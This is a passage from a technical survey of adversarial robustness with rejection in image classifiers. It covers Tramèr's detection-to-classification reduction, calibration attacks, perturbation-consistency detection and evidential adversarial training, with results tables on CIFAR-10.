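| 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |

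At γ = 4/255 the natural error is 37.1%. Since ε − γ is also 4/255, the bound on adversarial error is 37.1% too, and the measured adversarial error, 29.2%, is below it. The protection is substantial, but the system rejects 30% of the clean pictures and has to run an attack on every input. The protection also depends on that attack, because the system will accept pictures close to the boundary if misleading gradients make the attack fail.

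Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network with an additional "abstain" label, so that it doesn't need to run an attack at run time. In training, the network could give an attacked picture either the correct label or "abstain". Generating the training attacks by maximising the training loss often led to gradient masking, so they used losses based on logits instead. One version classified 64.4% of the clean pictures correctly and had an adversarial error of 28.2%. This is slightly better on both counts than the distance rule at γ = 4/255, even though the new network was tested against six attacks and the distance rule only against PGD.

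### Why robust rejection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn a detector, meaning a classifier that can reject inputs, into a classifier that never rejects. Suppose the detector labels a clean picture x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance ε of x. The new classifier then correctly labels every picture within ε/2 of x.

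Given an attacked picture x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts, returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

The search always finds a picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the returned label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

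Searching every picture within a given distance is infeasible for a deep network, so the construction isn't a practical defence. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector has already used, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If so, robust rejection at distance ε should be about as surprising as robust classification at ε/2. The argument would be much weaker if someone found a way to make classifiers more robust by using unlimited computation on each input.

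Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can serve as a robust detector at distance ε. This follows because, with γ = ε/2, the formulas for Laidlaw and Feizi's rule bound both natural and adversarial error by F(ε/2), the original classifier's robust error at ε/2. But the detector's clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Rejection can thus roughly double the distance at which a system is safe, but a much larger gain would imply a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robust accuracy with rejection was 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies 75% without rejection at 1.45. The best classifier then available reached 30% at that distance.

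One MNIST detector reportedly kept at least 74% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace it with the other picture. Tramèr blames such results mainly on weak testing. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't try to avoid detection, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

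Certified results agree closely with the theory. One classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies that an inefficient detector can reach 39% at 8/255. An efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result also passes the test. An error of 68% at ε = 0.03 implies a classifier with roughly 32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.015. This is far below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at almost the same distance.

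### Attacks on confidence itself

If a system acts on a classifier's confidence, an attacker can do damage without changing any labels. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made classifiers underconfident, overconfident, randomly confident or as badly calibrated as possible. With few queries, they seriously distorted the confidence of both convolutional and attention-based networks without changing the predicted labels. Existing defences and the ones they designed left significant weaknesses.

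An underconfidence attack makes the system reject inputs that it would have labelled correctly. Robust error with rejection doesn't count these rejections as failures, although they could make a service unusable. In the softRmax example, FGSM accidentally does this by pushing the confidence below the threshold without changing the label. When the classifier is already wrong, an overconfidence attack pushes its confidence above the threshold, so the system accepts the wrong label.

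Even an ordinary PGD attack can defeat a confidence threshold. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks and measured how well confidence separated clean pictures from attacked ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean picture gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.37 at ε = 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the larger budget, the networks were more confident on the attacked picture in about 98% of pairs, so a threshold would reject mostly clean pictures.

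Kalita and Singh tested an alternative score, perturbation consistency. To compute it, they apply six mild edits to a picture, such as a 2° rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and measure how often the label stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Under PGD, the score's AUROC was 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255.

On clean pictures, however, consistency added almost no information beyond confidence. For one group of networks, confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for consistency, which also took at least eight times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh prove that an edit can flip a label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the edit moves the logits. Among pictures with similar logit margins, the edits moved the logits about equally far whether the answer was right or wrong. The flips therefore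 mostly identified pictures with small logit margins, which confidence had already identified.

They then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector. The new attack tries to change the label and to keep the changed label stable under the six edits, with an adjustable weight on the second goal. These are the results at ε = 4/255 on four of the networks.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of consistency, clean against attacked |
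|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

At a weight of 5, the attacked pictures look even more stable than clean ones, but few of them are misclassified. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attack can rarely produce a picture that both fools the network and looks stable. The middle row is less reassuring because the attack still changed 70% of the labels, while detection fell much closer to chance. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim adversarial robustness.

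### Rejection in adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, but rejecting low-confidence answers works only if the networks' wrong answers are less confident than their correct ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared several training methods on this point. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all pictures that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. Lower values are better.

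AUGRC depends on the number of errors as well as on their ranking. If e is the error rate and A is the probability that a correct answer ranks as more certain than a wrong one, then

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A).

Solving this for A separates the two effects. The table uses the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, with AUGRC multiplied by 100.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | AUGRC | A |
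|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63 | 12.32 | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 52.92 | 12.82 | 0.93 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 55.38 | 10.70 | 0.97 |

TRADES and IKL-AT both train the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked pictures. They make fewer errors than standard adversarial training, but their confidence scores are worse at ranking those errors below correct predictions. For TRADES, the poorer ranking outweighs the gain in accuracy, so its AUGRC is worse. A tester who measured only robust accuracy would miss this.

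EV-AT (evidential adversarial training) is Sournac and colleagues' own method. The network gives each label i a number α_i of at least 1 as its evidence. The sum of these numbers over all labels measures the total evidence, and each label's probability is its α_i divided by that sum. Training fits the labels of clean pictures and penalises any change in the logarithms of the α_i under attack, to limit the false evidence an attack can create. In this comparison, EV-AT has a slightly lower robust accuracy than IKL-AT but a better AUGRC, so its advantage must come from how it ranks predictions by confidence.

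The high values of A may partly reflect the choice of attack. Sournac and colleagues use AutoAttack and PGD in their main tests, and these attacks look for wrong labels, not specifically for confident ones. An attack that maximises the probability of a wrong label, as Stutz and colleagues' does, could produce errors that rank much higher. Sournac and colleagues' results therefore support using EV-AT to reject the errors that standard attacks produce, but they don't establish how well it would withstand an attacker who knows the threshold.
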